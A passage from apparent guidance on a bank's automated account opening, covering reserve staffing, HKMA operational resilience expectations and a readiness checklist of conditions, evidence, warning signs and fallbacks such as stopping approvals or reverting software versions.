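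A bank without enough reserve staff can lower the daily cap on automatic approvals, or accept a longer wait during a stop and tell applicants how long it will be. It can decide how long a wait is acceptable in the same way it sets disruption limits for its critical operations, even if account opening is not one of them. Every bank had identified its critical operations and set these limits by the end of May 2026, according to the HKMA's *Operational Resilience* (2026). In good practices published in April, the HKMA (2026) also described improving continuity tests to shorten recovery times and leave a margin for more extreme disruptions. A drill with only a few reviewers on a quiet day would provide little margin.

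### Readiness checklist

The bank should meet every condition below before it opens full accounts automatically, and continue to check them afterwards.

| Condition | Evidence | Warning sign | What happens if it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system refers everyone who legally needs senior management's approval | Tests with known cases and several spellings of each name | It approves one of them | Stop approvals that the fault could affect, and seek approval for existing accounts |
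| Few staged attacks pass | Enough independent attacks for the account's limits, with results for each kind | A fake passes that the system used to stop | Refer applications on that route and recheck similar accounts |
| Genuine customers can get an account | Rates of wrongful refusal and abandonment for different groups | One group's rate rises | Offer that group another way to apply and find the cause |
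| Fraud losses stay within the bank's limit | Comparison with human-approved accounts of the same age | Losses rise above those of the comparison group | Return new customers to low limits |
| Blind review finds mistakes | Results from random files and planted forgeries | Reviewers miss more forgeries or hardly ever disagree | Retrain reviewers, check more files and lower the daily cap |
| Alerts cover linked applications and early transactions | Regular test alerts that reach an investigator | A data feed fails or alerts wait unread | Refer new applications until monitoring works |
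| Tests include the latest fraud methods | Date and result of a test for each new warning | A warning has no test | Refer applications that the method could affect |
| The bank controls software changes | A record of every version and its test results | Scores shift without a recorded change | Restore the old version or stop approvals |
| The bank can reconstruct a decision | An outsider can explain a random sample | Evidence or a version number is missing | Stop approvals until the records are complete |
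| A manager can stop approvals at any hour | Timed drills, including at weekends | A drill takes too long or nobody answers | Allow automatic approval only when a manager is on duty |
| Enough trained staff can take the work back | A current list of reserves and their recent test results | Reserves leave or stop practising | Lower the daily cap to a number the remaining staff can handle |
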